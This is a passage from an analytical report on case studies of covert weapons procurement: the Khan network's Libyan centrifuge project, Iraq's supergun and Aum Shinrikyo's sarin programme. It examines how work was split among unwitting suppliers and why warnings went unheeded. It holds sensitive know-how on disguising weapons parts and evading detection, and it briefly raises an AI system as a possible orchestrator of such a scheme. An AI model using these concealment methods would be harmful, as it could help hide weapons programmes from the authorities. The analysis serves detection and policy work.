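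American and European officials disagreed, telling reporters that the components were highly sophisticated and had few uses outside enrichment. Each side had a reason to prefer its version. SCOPE's majority shareholder was the son of Malaysia's prime minister, and the police report includes a long defense of the country's legal record. The American government wanted Malaysia to take the case seriously. The specialists had also worked from photographs, which would not have shown how precisely the parts were made. A centrifuge engineer who examined the parts themselves might have been more certain.

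Some details support the company's account. The network would have had less reason to hide the drawings from people who already knew the purpose. SCOPE also sent the parts in wooden boxes with its own logo, which would have been careless if its managers knew they were supplying a secret weapons programme. Albright and Hinderstein thought the owners seemed unaware of the network's activities.

The workers were probably unwitting. The managers may have been too, but their own account suggests that they had arranged their business to avoid finding out, much like Krook's workers who prefer not to ask. A supplier who never asks is nearly as useful to the network as one who has been deceived, and the network has to tell fewer lies.

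### The workshop in South Africa

Tradefin, an engineering company outside Johannesburg, knew much more about what it was making. The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reconstructed the deal from court records, police statements and interviews after police raided the factory in September 2004.

The deal began at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a businessman who had worked with South Africa's former nuclear programme, to find a company that could build some pipework. Tahir told him the pipework was for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates and offered him a $1 million commission. "I couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that," Wisser later told the police. He was going through an expensive divorce and wanted the money.

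Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, Tradefin's owner, who had worked on uranium enrichment for the South African government in the 1980s. Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he knew the system was for a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said Meyer did not know where it would go. Tahir refused to meet Meyer and passed messages through Wisser.

The work required more expertise than following good instructions would have. The original drawings were so poor that Meyer complained, and Wisser lent him an engineer, Daniel Geiges, to improve them and help supervise. Wisser and Geiges both told the authorities they had thought the equipment was for water purification. A magistrate found that this explanation lacked "the ring of truth", given Wisser's experience of the nuclear industry.

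By May 2003, the completed system stood two storeys high. Two men who said they were Egyptian spent a week inspecting and testing it. Meyer gave them a list of questions, including who would receive the system, but they never answered. Soon afterwards he received a payment that, according to Wisser, came from Libya and alarmed him. The workers then took the system apart and packed the parts into 11 freight containers in the order someone would need to unpack them. The director of South Africa's counter-proliferation office, who took part in the raid, estimated that the 200 tons of equipment was worth about $33 million.

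The Los Angeles Times reported that the South African system would serve 1,000 centrifuges, which could make enough material for several bombs a year. Albright and Hinderstein's figures for the whole Libyan order imply about one bomb a year for 1,000 machines. The plant would still have needed the system, since centrifuges are useless without a way to feed them.

According to Meyer's lawyer, the system stood in an open part of the factory where any visitor could see it. If so, its size alone did not give it away, because most visitors would have seen a large arrangement of pipes and pumps, which is common in an industrial area. Meyer recognised it because he had done this kind of work before. The network needed someone with that experience, so it could not keep him completely ignorant.

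In an earlier Libyan project that did not involve Khan's network, as in Meyer's case, the client could conceal its name more easily than the nature of the work. The IAEA found that engineers at a foreign company drew up detailed designs in 1986 for several nuclear facilities, including a plant to recover plutonium from used reactor fuel. The engineers knew that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but they did not know who the client was. The surviving documents lacked the most sensitive parts of the designs.

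The people who worked on the network's Libyan project therefore knew different amounts:

| People involved | What they apparently knew |
|---|---|
| Khan and Tahir | The product, the customer and the purpose |
| The consultant at SCOPE | The product and, according to the police, the arrangements for Libya |
| European suppliers who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s | Some probably knew that the goods could be for centrifuges |
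| Tradefin's owner | The system was for uranium enrichment, but he did not know the customer |
| SCOPE's managers | By their own account, only that they had an order for precision parts |
| SCOPE's workers | The parts were supposedly for oil and gas companies in Dubai |
| Many other suppliers | The goods looked like ordinary industrial equipment |

Breivik and Toft think that probably only a few people in each workshop knew the real purpose. Those few seem to have been concentrated where the work was difficult.

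### How the network came to light

The Washington Times (2004) reported that American agencies put Khan under electronic surveillance in 2000 and intercepted a communication about him and Tahir in early October 2003. Albright and Hinderstein also write that the network had been partly penetrated by 2000. By 2003, Western intelligence services had informers inside it, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

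The informers and intercepts led to the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship that had picked up containers in Dubai. An American satellite followed the ship as it left the Suez Canal on 4 October 2003. The ship diverted to Taranto in southern Italy at the request of the authorities. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and lorries took five of them to a guarded warehouse. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts in boxes with SCOPE's logo.

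The officials found those parts because they already knew where to look, but they left centrifuge parts from Turkey on board the same ship. The Turkish parts reached Libya in March 2004, after it had given up its weapons programme, and the Libyans reported them to the Americans and the IAEA. Tahir claimed that he sent another shipment of electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks after the seizure and that nobody stopped it. Even with informers in the network, intelligence agencies did not know everything the workshops were sending.

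The seizure strengthened the American and British position in talks with Libya, which publicly renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003. Documents and equipment found there led investigators to other suppliers. When American officials asked South African police to look into Tradefin that same month, the police missed the 11 containers and found only the records of one machine that the company had imported and returned. Wisser urged Meyer to melt down the system and burn the drawings. Meyer was reluctant to destroy something that belonged to a client and that, his lawyer said, he considered a work of art. The containers were still in the factory when the police raided it nine months later.

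The Arms Control Association instead attributes Khan's downfall to his customers, because Iran told the IAEA in October 2003 that it had used foreign suppliers. The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns Iran and the other Libya. Together, these events put Pakistan under pressure to act, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004) quotes him as saying that the activities had been "invariably initiated at my behest". Pakistan's president pardoned him but kept him under house arrest.

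None of these accounts mentions a workshop that went to the authorities before the seizure. The closest thing to an early customs warning came in Britain, where investigator Atif Amin uncovered evidence in 2000 that the network was supplying Libya, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, then took him off the case. It may have feared that a customs investigation would alert the network, but that is a guess.

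Several people had reported Khan much earlier. A Dutch colleague, Frits Veerman, says he told his superiors in 1975 that Khan was behaving suspiciously. Dutch intelligence was already watching Khan, but American officials wanted to learn more about his contacts and persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. Scientists at Khan's own laboratory supposedly warned Pakistani officials in 1998. The simple probability formula assumes that one report ends a project, but several reports over more than two decades did not end this one.

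The contractors' silence is still some evidence of how likely they were to report. In 2006, the IAEA's director said that the agency had found 30 companies involved in the network. If each had a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, all 30 would have stayed silent only about 4 per cent of the time. With a 2 per cent chance, that rises to about 55 per cent. This suggests that the chance was low in this case, but it may be higher in other projects. Some of the companies knew what they were doing and did not want to report themselves. Albright and Hinderstein also found that the network looked for countries with capable factories but weak export laws or little knowledge of nuclear technology. And a network exposed by a supplier at its first order would be much less famous, so the well-known cases tend to be those in which suppliers stayed silent.

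### What Libya had by the end

Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its programme. By then it had spent what is usually estimated as at least $100 million on the network's goods. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, recalled that when his officials mentioned this figure, the Libyans said they thought the price was $200 million.

The IAEA reported that Libya completed its first successful test of a single centrifuge, one of the older type, by October 2000. Libya then began installing three small cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya said it had never used nuclear material in the tests, and the IAEA found nothing to contradict its claim that it had produced no enriched uranium.

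Large quantities of parts for the newer centrifuges began to arrive in December 2002, but none were rotating parts, so Libya could not assemble a complete centrifuge from them. The network had planned to make the rotating parts in South Africa and had sent Tradefin a special machine to do so. Tradefin could not obtain the right material and eventually returned the machine, which later turned up in Libya.

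Libya also had about two tonnes of uranium gas and documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on the design, and judged that it could not make the components.

Despite these results, the project might still have succeeded. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya could have assembled the centrifuge plant in about four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. The 11 containers in South Africa held a system that the workshop had tested, and new parts were arriving from Malaysia until the seizure. However, their estimate depends on someone supplying the rotating parts and the Libyans learning to run the machines. According to RUSI's commentary, experts still disagree about how much Libya would have gained, because much of the equipment hardly left its packing crates.

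Iran got much more from the network than Libya did. It received drawings and sample machines in the late 1980s, and by 2023 it had developed at least ten centrifuge models and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium. Iran had far more time than Libya, bought a lot of equipment through its own channels, and had engineers who could find and fix flaws in a design. The comparison suggests that a customer's own staff matter at least as much as the parts, but two countries with such different histories are too little evidence to be sure.

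### The work that needed insiders

Khan's network showed that companies in many countries can each make some of the parts for centrifuges, and that some of those companies may never learn what the parts are for. The network did not manage to divide up the work of checking the parts, fitting them together or choosing whom to trust in the same way.

The checks required people who could recognize a good part. Tinner supervised SCOPE's production for a year and a half. In South Africa, an experienced enrichment engineer needed another engineer's help with the drawings, and the client still sent two inspectors for a week. Quality was still a problem, and some of the network's second-hand goods were so bad that Khan had to replace them.

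Assembling the parts was harder still. The network had promised Libya a complete plant and continuing technical help, which shows that its organisers did not expect Libya to manage with the parts alone. They also supplied a workshop, called Machine Shop 1001, where Libyans could make parts. Tahir said that seven or eight Libyan technicians had twice gone to Spain to learn how to use one of its machines. All this meant that more people would have to know at least part of the plan.

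The network also relied on old friendships and shared secrets where a normal company would rely on contracts and courts. Wisser knew Tahir and another middleman from earlier deals, and he had known Meyer since South Africa's nuclear programme. When Meyer complained that he was still owed money, Wisser says he paid him about $150,000 of his own money. Strangers found it hard to do business even when one had the goods and the other wanted them, as Iraq's response to Khan's offer shows.

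These insiders also became the best witnesses. After his arrest, Tahir told the Malaysian police about suppliers in several countries, but not about the South African workshop. Meyer gave evidence against his associates in return for having the charges against him dropped. SCOPE's workers, by contrast, could have told the police very little about the network.

Khan also had advantages that few orchestrators could copy. He ran a government laboratory with access to cargo planes, and its shipments did not go through customs. Pakistan's programme had spent years making his centrifuges work, so he could give customers a sample machine and suppliers a tested design. A private group starting with nothing would have to do this development itself before it knew which parts to order, because machinists who thought they were making oil and gas equipment could not do it for them.

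## Case: Iraq's supergun and the petrochemical pipes

The published accounts of the Khan network mention no workshop that went to the authorities before the seizure. In the case of Iraq's supergun, a British forging company told officials in 1988 that an order for steel tubes looked odd. Parts for the gun kept leaving Britain anyway until April 1990, when customs officers stopped the last batch of barrel sections.

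### Gerald Bull and Project Babylon

Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, wanted to put satellites into orbit with a gun, which he hoped would be cheaper than a rocket. In the 1960s he led a research project that fired a projectile more than 110 miles up. He later sold artillery designs to governments. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks weapons programmes, lists China, South Africa and Iraq among his clients. He went to prison for illegally selling weapons to South Africa.

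In 1988, Iraq hired Bull to build what would have been the largest gun in the world. The contract for Project Babylon covered two full-sized guns and a smaller prototype for $25 million, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica's *Babylon Gun*.

| | Prototype | Full-sized gun |
|---|---|---|
| Bore | 350 millimetres | 1,000 millimetres |
| Barrel length | 40 to 62 metres, depending on the account | 156 metres |
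| Claimed range | Hundreds of miles | 1,000 kilometres or 1,000 miles, depending on the account |
| Outcome | Iraq built and fired it | Nobody assembled it |

The Federation of American Scientists reports that the full-sized gun was meant to fire a 600-kilogram projectile 1,000 kilometres, or to put a heavier, rocket-assisted one into orbit. Hussein Kamel, an Iraqi general who defected, said it was for long-range attack and for blinding spy satellites by spraying them with a sticky material. In July 1991, Iraq admitted that it wanted guns able to fire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons up to 1,000 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Releases Iraqi ‘Supergun’ Photos; Device to Be Destroyed*. The two range figures may differ because someone confused kilometres with miles. Bull's interest in satellites may have been sincere, but the same gun could have both launched satellites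 and fired weapons.

### An order for pipes

The barrel was to be assembled from sections that looked like industrial pipes. Each full-sized gun needed 26, according to Royal Armouries' *Voice of the Guns*. A section at one of the Imperial War Museums weighs about 45 tons. The steel company Sheffield Forgemasters made the sections, and Walter Somers, a forging company in the West Midlands, also made tubes for the project. Factories in Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland supplied other parts.

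The buyers said the tubes were for a petrochemical plant. Peter Lilley, then Britain's trade secretary, told Parliament that the orders carried the number of a genuine Iraqi project called PC2 (Hansard, 1990). His department had been promoting PC2 contracts to British exporters, so a manufacturer who looked up the project would have found that it existed and that the British government approved of it.

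Walter Somers was suspicious anyway. In 1996, The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* printed extracts from an official inquiry, including a Security Service note from July 1988. According to the note, Bull's company, Space Research Corporation, had asked a firm, apparently Walter Somers, for two tubes without naming the customer or saying what they were for. The firm reported this to defence intelligence staff. A Ministry of Defence scientist reviewed the specifications and thought the tubes might be pressure vessels or gun barrels. He thought nuclear equipment was possible but unlikely.

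Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative member of Parliament, also helped the company. Miller said he had approached the trade department, the Ministry of Defence and, he believed, a third agency on the company's behalf. He offered them the choice of having Walter Somers withdraw from the contract, complete it so that officials could trace the goods, or simply carry on. He said he repeated the offer a year later.

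That summer, the trade department received three inquiries about tubes, as Nicholas Ridley, Lilley's predecessor, told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). In June, Walter Somers asked whether it needed a licence to send tubes to Space Research Corporation in Belgium. In July, Forgemasters asked about tubes that Iraq would use to make polyethylene, a plastic. In August, Walter Somers asked another question about that contract. The department decided that none of the tubes needed a licence.

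As Ridley described them, the June inquiry named a company known for designing guns, and the July inquiry named a country under a British arms embargo. Together, they would have given a much better reason to worry than either did alone, but different officials had handled them. According to the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1990), the trade department involved the Ministry of Defence in the Walter Somers case but dealt with Forgemasters by itself.

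Walter Somers also told the department that someone had approached the company about aiming equipment for Iraq. Officials replied that they would not license such equipment. Lilley said officials took no further action because they saw no connection with any other order.

### The seizure at Teesport

On 10 April 1990, customs officers at Teesport in north-east England detained eight large steel tubes about to leave for Iraq. The crates carried the name of an Iraqi ministry and the words "Petrochemical project", as MacKinnon and Bellamy reported in *Customs detain `biggest gun in the world'* (1990). Ministry of Defence experts inspected the tubes and related documents and concluded that the tubes were parts of a gun.

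Accounts differ on what alerted customs. MacKinnon and Bellamy wrote that officers were suspicious of the export paperwork, while the Federation of American Scientists mentions an anonymous tip. One member of Parliament claimed the information came from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The government later said that in late March it had seen a clear link between the British tubes and an Iraqi gun project, which suggests that the officers had help spotting the tubes. If somebody did tip them off, the seizure is poor evidence that a port inspector can recognise a disguised weapon part.

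A gunman had already shot Bull dead outside his Brussels flat on 22 March. Christopher Cowley, a metallurgist who had worked with Bull on the gun, later accused Mossad of the killing when he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee.

Most of the barrel sections had already left for Iraq, but eight of the planned 52 never did, so the gun remained incomplete, according to a caption in UN Photo's *United Nations Team Carries out Inspections*. The other 44 would have been more than enough for one barrel of 26 sections, and the caption does not explain why Iraq could not build one from them. Perhaps sections from different parts of the barrel were not interchangeable, or other essential parts were missing.

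Authorities in Turkey and Greece stopped other parts that were travelling by road. The Greeks detained Paul Ashwell, a British lorry driver, and charged him with importing a gun. *Middle East*, a confidential telegram from the US Embassy in London to Washington, records that a British minister did not believe Ashwell had knowingly committed an offence. Ashwell seems to have been a clear example of an unwitting contractor. His job did not require him to compare the load with an engineering drawing, and his ignorance made him useful to the buyers.

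### Doubts that it was a gun

Forgemasters denied that it had made a gun. Its chief executive, Phillip Wright, predicted that a gun built from the pipes "would probably blow itself to pieces" (Los Angeles Times, *British Firm Denies Making ‘Super Gun’ for Iraq*). Henry Dodds of Jane's Defence Weekly told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that he was not completely certain the tubes were for a gun. He thought they were most likely for a satellite launcher, because a shell fired that far would be inaccurate.

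Wright, unlike Dodds, had an obvious interest in believing that his company had made pipes. Dodds's doubt about accuracy was reasonable, but a satellite launcher of this kind would still have been a gun. The main question was settled in 1991, when Iraq admitted to the project and United Nations inspectors visited the prototype on a hillside north of Baghdad. A defence minister told Parliament that the prototype's barrel tubes and seals were believed to be British (Hansard, 1991). Iraqi officials said they had fired it once, which answers Wright's prediction only for this smaller gun, since nobody ever fired the larger one.

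### Who knew what

Ridley told Parliament a week after the seizure that his department had learned only in the previous few days that the tubes were for a gun. He said the government had "recently" become aware of an Iraqi project to build one. Both statements became part of a long argument over what officials had known.

Customs charged Cowley and Peter Mitchell, the managing director of Walter Somers, with breaking export law. But a government lawyer advised that the 1988 warnings made a conviction unlikely, The Herald reported from the official inquiry. According to Connett's *Advice on supergun 'ignored'* (1994), senior customs officials pressed for a trial even though they knew the chance of success was below 50 per cent. The Attorney General refused, and the prosecution withdrew the charges in November 1990. No jury heard the evidence about what either man knew, so the outcome is little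 evidence of whether they were deceived.

The House of Commons Trade and Industry Committee then investigated, and heard its last witnesses in February 1992. But the government would not help it hear from two former Ministry of Defence officials. Sir Richard Scott, a judge, had much better access when he examined the supergun as part of a wider inquiry into arms sales to Iraq. The inquiry published its report in 1996.

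Scott found that the intelligence services had known about the gun project since at least September 1989. Someone drafting Ridley's statement had replaced "last year" with "recently", which Scott considered likely to mislead. He also found that the trade department knew in June 1988 that the Walter Somers order had "possible military implications" (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today*, 1996). Lilley had told Parliament that the department first learned this in April 1990.

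The government's best defence was that it could have known about an Iraqi gun without knowing that British companies were making it. Lord Waddington, speaking for the government (Hansard, 1992), said that the connection became clear only in late March 1990, though he conceded that the 1988 decision not to require licences had been wrong. Scott's evidence partly supports this defence, because the intelligence report that reached ministers did not mention British companies. But Scott also found that before October 1989, some officials had reason to suspect that the Walter Somers tubes were probably artillery barrels.

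These officials worked in different places. The trade department made no written record of what Miller and Walter Somers had told it, or of its own advice to the company, so its licensing staff could not connect the Walter Somers and Forgemasters orders. Scott thought the failure "went further than mere muddle", because officials had a system for sharing such information and did not use it. The department could have seen the aggregate signature of the two orders in its own files if it had kept them properly.

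### The label and the specification

A weapon part can have an innocent label but an odd specification. An orchestrator can easily change the label, which only shows a customs officer what the sender claims is in the crate. The specification is much harder to change, because the manufacturer needs to know what the part must withstand and how precisely it must fit, and those requirements have to suit the real purpose or the weapon won't work.

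The manufacturer may therefore notice a problem long before customs does. According to the US Embassy's telegram, Miller said the companies were concerned because Iraq's specifications did not match the supposed use. An officer at Teesport who saw only a crate and a form could not have made that comparison. In Malaysia, Khan's network reduced the risk of a manufacturer noticing by choosing parts that machinists could easily explain and taking the drawings back.

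A plausible label can still reassure a manufacturer who has the drawing. Ridley told Parliament that making polyethylene involves very high pressures, which would give a steelmaker a reason to expect unusually strong tubes. Forgemasters accepted the order described as petrochemical pipes, but Wright said it had refused when Iraq openly asked for a gun barrel. The company made gun barrels, so it had the relevant expertise, but it also had a certificate naming the end user and a reply from the government that it took as a "green light".

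That reply may have done more harm than silence, because a worried supplier who asks an official and is told that no licence is needed has less reason to keep asking and a good defence if he is later prosecuted. Joyce Quin, speaking for the opposition in Hansard (1990), argued that companies needed far more help from the department if they were to answer for every possible use of their products. Tim Sainsbury, a trade minister, replied that exporters must take reasonable steps to find out what they are making and disclose all the relevant facts. His answer is weaker where a company has already reported its doubts, as Walter Somers had.

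In the earlier probability calculation, a report counted only if someone noticed a problem, decided to report it and reached an official who acted. Suppose the first two steps each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, but officials act on only one report in twenty. The chance that the order leads to action is about 4 per cent. Training suppliers to be more observant would hardly raise that chance, but better record-keeping in one government office might raise it a great deal.

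A telltale step reveals a project only if the observer considers the real purpose possible. Ian Hogg, who had taught the design of large guns, told MacKinnon and Bellamy that he thought this kind of gun had gone out of use at the end of the Second World War. Scott called the project "an almost unbelievable concept". In 1988 even a specialist who recognised a gun barrel might have looked at its size and decided that he was wrong. Experts had similarly dismissed the enrichment method that Iraq was secretly using in the same years.

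### Parts that were harder to explain

The barrel was the largest part of the gun but one of the easier parts to disguise, because industry also uses long, strong steel tubes. Other parts have fewer innocent uses. Aiming equipment has no use in a chemical plant, and officials rejected it as soon as Walter Somers mentioned it. But they treated the equipment as a separate problem and missed what it implied about the tubes.

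The breech closes the rear of the barrel and must contain the explosion, and the recoil system absorbs the kick. Either part could puzzle an engineer who thought he was working on a petrochemical plant. In Hansard (1992), a member of Parliament asked the government to investigate a Swiss company over breechblocks and recoil systems for the gun. This is only an allegation, which the minister's answer neither confirmed nor denied.

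Propellant would be harder still to pass off as petrochemical equipment. But a company that already supplies armies might see an order for it as ordinary business, so the suspicious facts would be who ordered it and how much. Iraq also had its own explosives works. An inspection log on GulfLINK (1997), an American archive of Gulf War documents, describes Iraqi workers destroying two tons of supergun propellant at one of them in October 1991. A government can give such conspicuous work to its own arms factories and order the pipes from foreign suppliers.

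The gun's purpose would have been hardest to hide from the people who assembled and tested it. Someone who machined a single tube might have believed it was a pipe, but the crew that bolted the tubes together, raised them on a hillside and loaded a projectile could not have.

### A poor way to kill thousands of people

The full-sized gun would have been an inefficient weapon. Even if the whole 600-kilogram projectile were explosive and every shot hit a city like wartime London, the V-2 figures and Fetter's rule for explosive energy imply about four deaths per shot. Killing 2,000 people would therefore take more than 500 shots, and a slow-firing, fixed gun would have needed a long time to do that.

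Chemical shells would have been far more dangerous. If the whole projectile were nerve agent, the Office of Technology Assessment's mid-range estimates would imply roughly 240 to 480 deaths per shot, and fewer than ten shots might reach the same total. A single nuclear shell might be enough. In both cases, though, most of the danger would come from the payload, and the gun would only deliver it, which Iraq already had missiles to do.

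The gun also could not have moved to escape a counterattack after firing, and each shot would have produced a large flash and sent a shell to a great height. During the Second World War, British bombers wrecked a German site for giant fixed guns before it could shell London. Anyone who found the Iraqi barrel could have worked out roughly where it was aimed, because the hillside set its direction.

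Outsiders might not have found the full-sized gun as soon as Iraq built it. Inspectors found the prototype still standing on its concrete base months after the 1991 air war. In November 1990, Quin quoted a press report that three British-built guns might be "somewhere in Iraq", aimed at allied forces in Saudi Arabia. The full-sized barrel would have been at least two and a half times as long as the prototype's and much harder to overlook, but the first shot would have revealed the gun far more reliably than the building work.

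### A government as the customer

The supergun case shows that established engineering companies can make major parts of a weapon while at least some of the people involved believe, or say they believe, that they are making something else. It is weaker evidence that a private group or an AI system could hire strangers to do the same, because much of what made the cover story convincing came from Iraq being a state. Iraq had a real petrochemical project with a real project number, a ministry to name on the crates, and enough money for parts that few private buyers would order. A customer with no factory would find it much harder to explain why he needed dozens of steel tubes, each as heavy as a loaded lorry.

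Being a government also had a disadvantage. Britain had an arms embargo against Iraq, so officials had a reason to be careful when they saw Iraq's name that they might not have had with a little-known company in another country. Private buyers would attract less political attention, but suppliers would probably want to know more about who they were and how they would pay.

Bull designed the gun and headed the company that placed the orders, so his death might have ended a private project, but Iraq had its own engineers and some of his hardware. In 1995, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica, United Nations inspectors obtained information about an Iraqi design for another supergun, with a 600-millimetre bore.

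## Case: Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes

Iraq could order gun parts in the name of a real ministry and industrial project. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had no government behind it, so its experience is closer to what a private orchestrator would face. The sect tried to make both chemical and biological weapons, but only its chemical weapons killed anyone.

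### The sect and the people who studied it

Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga school. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says that Asahara first prophesied that he and his followers would prevent the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally decided that they should start it themselves. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary elections of 1990, when the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

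By 1995 Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members and two dozen or so properties in Japan. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put the sect's worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, most of them in Russia, and its assets at more than $1 billion. The investigators called their findings preliminary, but nobody doubts that the sect was rich. It also recruited scientists. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research, and another senior member was a physician.

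Most of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical programme because it had killed people. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. They were recalling events from more than a decade earlier, but their accounts make Aum the best-documented attempt by a private group at either kind of weapon. Bleek worked on the early stages of the team's research, so his account is not an independent check on it.

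### Two programmes, one set of deaths

In 1990, members drove trucks around the Tokyo region and sprayed a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, a poison made by bacteria. Their targets included two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the police noticed nothing.

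The sect tried again in 1993, this time mainly with the bacterium that causes anthrax. It sprayed its product from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential area, and later from a truck. Some birds and pets apparently died, though Bleek says it is unclear whether the spray killed them. There were no known human casualties.

Danzig's team estimated from members' accounts that the sect had made about 450 tonnes of the botulinum liquid. The calculation of how little biological agent an attacker would need assumed that the agent worked, but Aum's liquid was apparently harmless. Even handling hundreds of tonnes of it did not expose the programme.

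After the arrests in 1995, some reports made the biological programme sound more successful than it was. The Senate investigators listed anthrax and botulism among the weapons the sect had produced. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (1999) argued that the programme had failed completely and that writers kept repeating misinformation about it.

The chemical programme began in earnest in 1993. According to a chronology from Japan's Ministry of Justice, the sect nearly completed a plant for making sarin, a nerve agent, between November 1993 and late December 1994. The plant stood at Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji, in a building the sect called Satyam No. 7. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin in a residential part of the city of Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995, they released it in five train cars on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour.

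The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives the official toll as 8 dead in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. More recent accounts put the Tokyo death toll at 14. Even the successful programme therefore killed far too few people to count as mass harm.

### Why the chemical programme got further

Danzig's explanation is hands-on skill, the practical part of the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that someone with the right training can follow a recipe for chemical weapons. The head of the biological programme had scientific training but lacked practical experience with the organisms he was trying to grow.

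Bleek accepts that such skill matters but thinks the sect's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task. If he is right, a more careful group might do better. He also thinks the sect faced a series of obstacles, and that if it had overcome one, the next would probably have stopped it. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), Rosenau concluded that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons may be much harder than many had claimed. Asahara himself decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

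The result fits Danzig's explanation, but a single pair of programmes can't separate the difficulty of biology from the ability of the people who attempted it. Different specialists led the technical work, and the sect may have happened to recruit a good chemist and no good bacteriologist. The chemical programme also started later, when the leaders had more experience of running secret projects.

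The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) takes a darker view of the chemical programme, arguing that with perhaps only a little more time or luck, the sect could have killed tens of thousands of people. The article gives no calculation for this figure, which is about a thousand times the death toll of the sect's two sarin attacks. But the plant at Kamikuishiki was nearly complete, so the police had good reason to fear a much worse attack than the one that took place.

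### The signs before the subway attack

Takashi Kakimi, who headed the criminal affairs bureau of Japan's National Police Agency at the time of the investigation, published a book about it in 2025, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* The table combines a review of that book, Bleek's account, and *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?* (Schreiber, 2026).

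| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | A lawyer who opposed the sect vanished with his wife and baby son; a follower later gave the police a tip | The police did not solve the case until after the subway attack |
| 1993 | Neighbours complained of a foul smell and a residue around a sect building | The police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack |
| June 1994 | The Matsumoto victims included a judge hearing a land case against the sect | Local police concentrated on a resident |
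| By August 1994 | Police traced chemical purchases to a company linked to the sect, and found sarin mentioned in a sect newsletter from before the Matsumoto attack | The National Police Agency realised that the sect was dangerous |
| September 1994 | Fumes had killed plants near the sect's site in Yamanashi, the prefecture that includes Kamikuishiki | The agency ordered soil tests |
| November 1994 | The soil contained sarin residue | Officials discussed a raid but set no date |
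| January 1995 | The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the residue on its front page | Police had still not raided the site |
| February 1995 | Members kidnapped a notary's office manager in Tokyo, who died | The police planned a raid for 22 March |

Several of these signs were weak by themselves, since factories smell, companies buy chemicals, and a crime against a judge may have nothing to do with his cases. Together they formed an aggregate signature, but until the autumn of 1994 different police forces held different parts of it. Nagano's police knew about the chemical purchases and the crime against the judge, while Kanagawa's knew about the missing lawyer, the newsletter and the complaint about dead plants.

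The sect bought its ingredients through shell companies, as the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported, and the police traced the purchases within about a month of the Matsumoto attack. The records existed before the attack, but nobody had a reason to search them for signs of a nerve-agent plant until people had died. None of these accounts mentions a seller who raised the alarm before then.

The soil test was different, because sarin residue has almost no innocent explanation. A Nagano detective had collected the samples near the sect's buildings while posing as a hiker picking wild vegetables. The forensic laboratory reported its result on 16 November 1994, about four months before the subway attack. After that, the police could recognise the project but still had to decide what to do about it.

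### Why the police waited

The police feared for the lives of officers who would enter a nerve-agent plant. They needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency and had to consult prosecutors. The National Police Agency also wanted to use Tokyo's investigators, but only the forces in Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa had jurisdiction, because there was no known case against the sect in the capital. The kidnapping in February gave Tokyo's police jurisdiction, and the search warrant for the planned raid named it as the offence.

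Religion also gave the sect some protection. The Los Angeles Times describes it as hiding behind its religious status, and the police did not act on complaints from neighbours, parents and former members. Journalists had reason to be careful too, because the sect started more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of gaining legal recognition as a religion in 1989, and some reporters who investigated it were physically attacked.

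Kakimi regrets that the police did not raid the sect earlier. "We didn't expect an attack," he told The Japan Times (2025). Another officer on the case told the reviewer of Kakimi's book that nobody could have foreseen it. This is hard to accept, since somebody had already released sarin in a Japanese city and the police had found its residue beside the sect's plant. In January 1995, a Japanese magazine had also published a warning by Kyle Olson, an American weapons specialist, that Tokyo's subway was vulnerable to a gas attack.

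Some of the sect's other projects made the group easy to underestimate. Members were interested in earthquake machines and giant floating mirrors in space, and they bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium. A visitor who saw only the biological laboratory might have concluded that the members could not make anything dangerous.

Discovery did not end this project and may even have brought the attack forward. The sect apparently struck two days before the police raid to create a diversion. Six of its followers worked for the Tokyo police, so it may have had a warning from inside. It could also have learned of the raid from a weekly magazine, which reported on 16 March that the police were preparing a major one.

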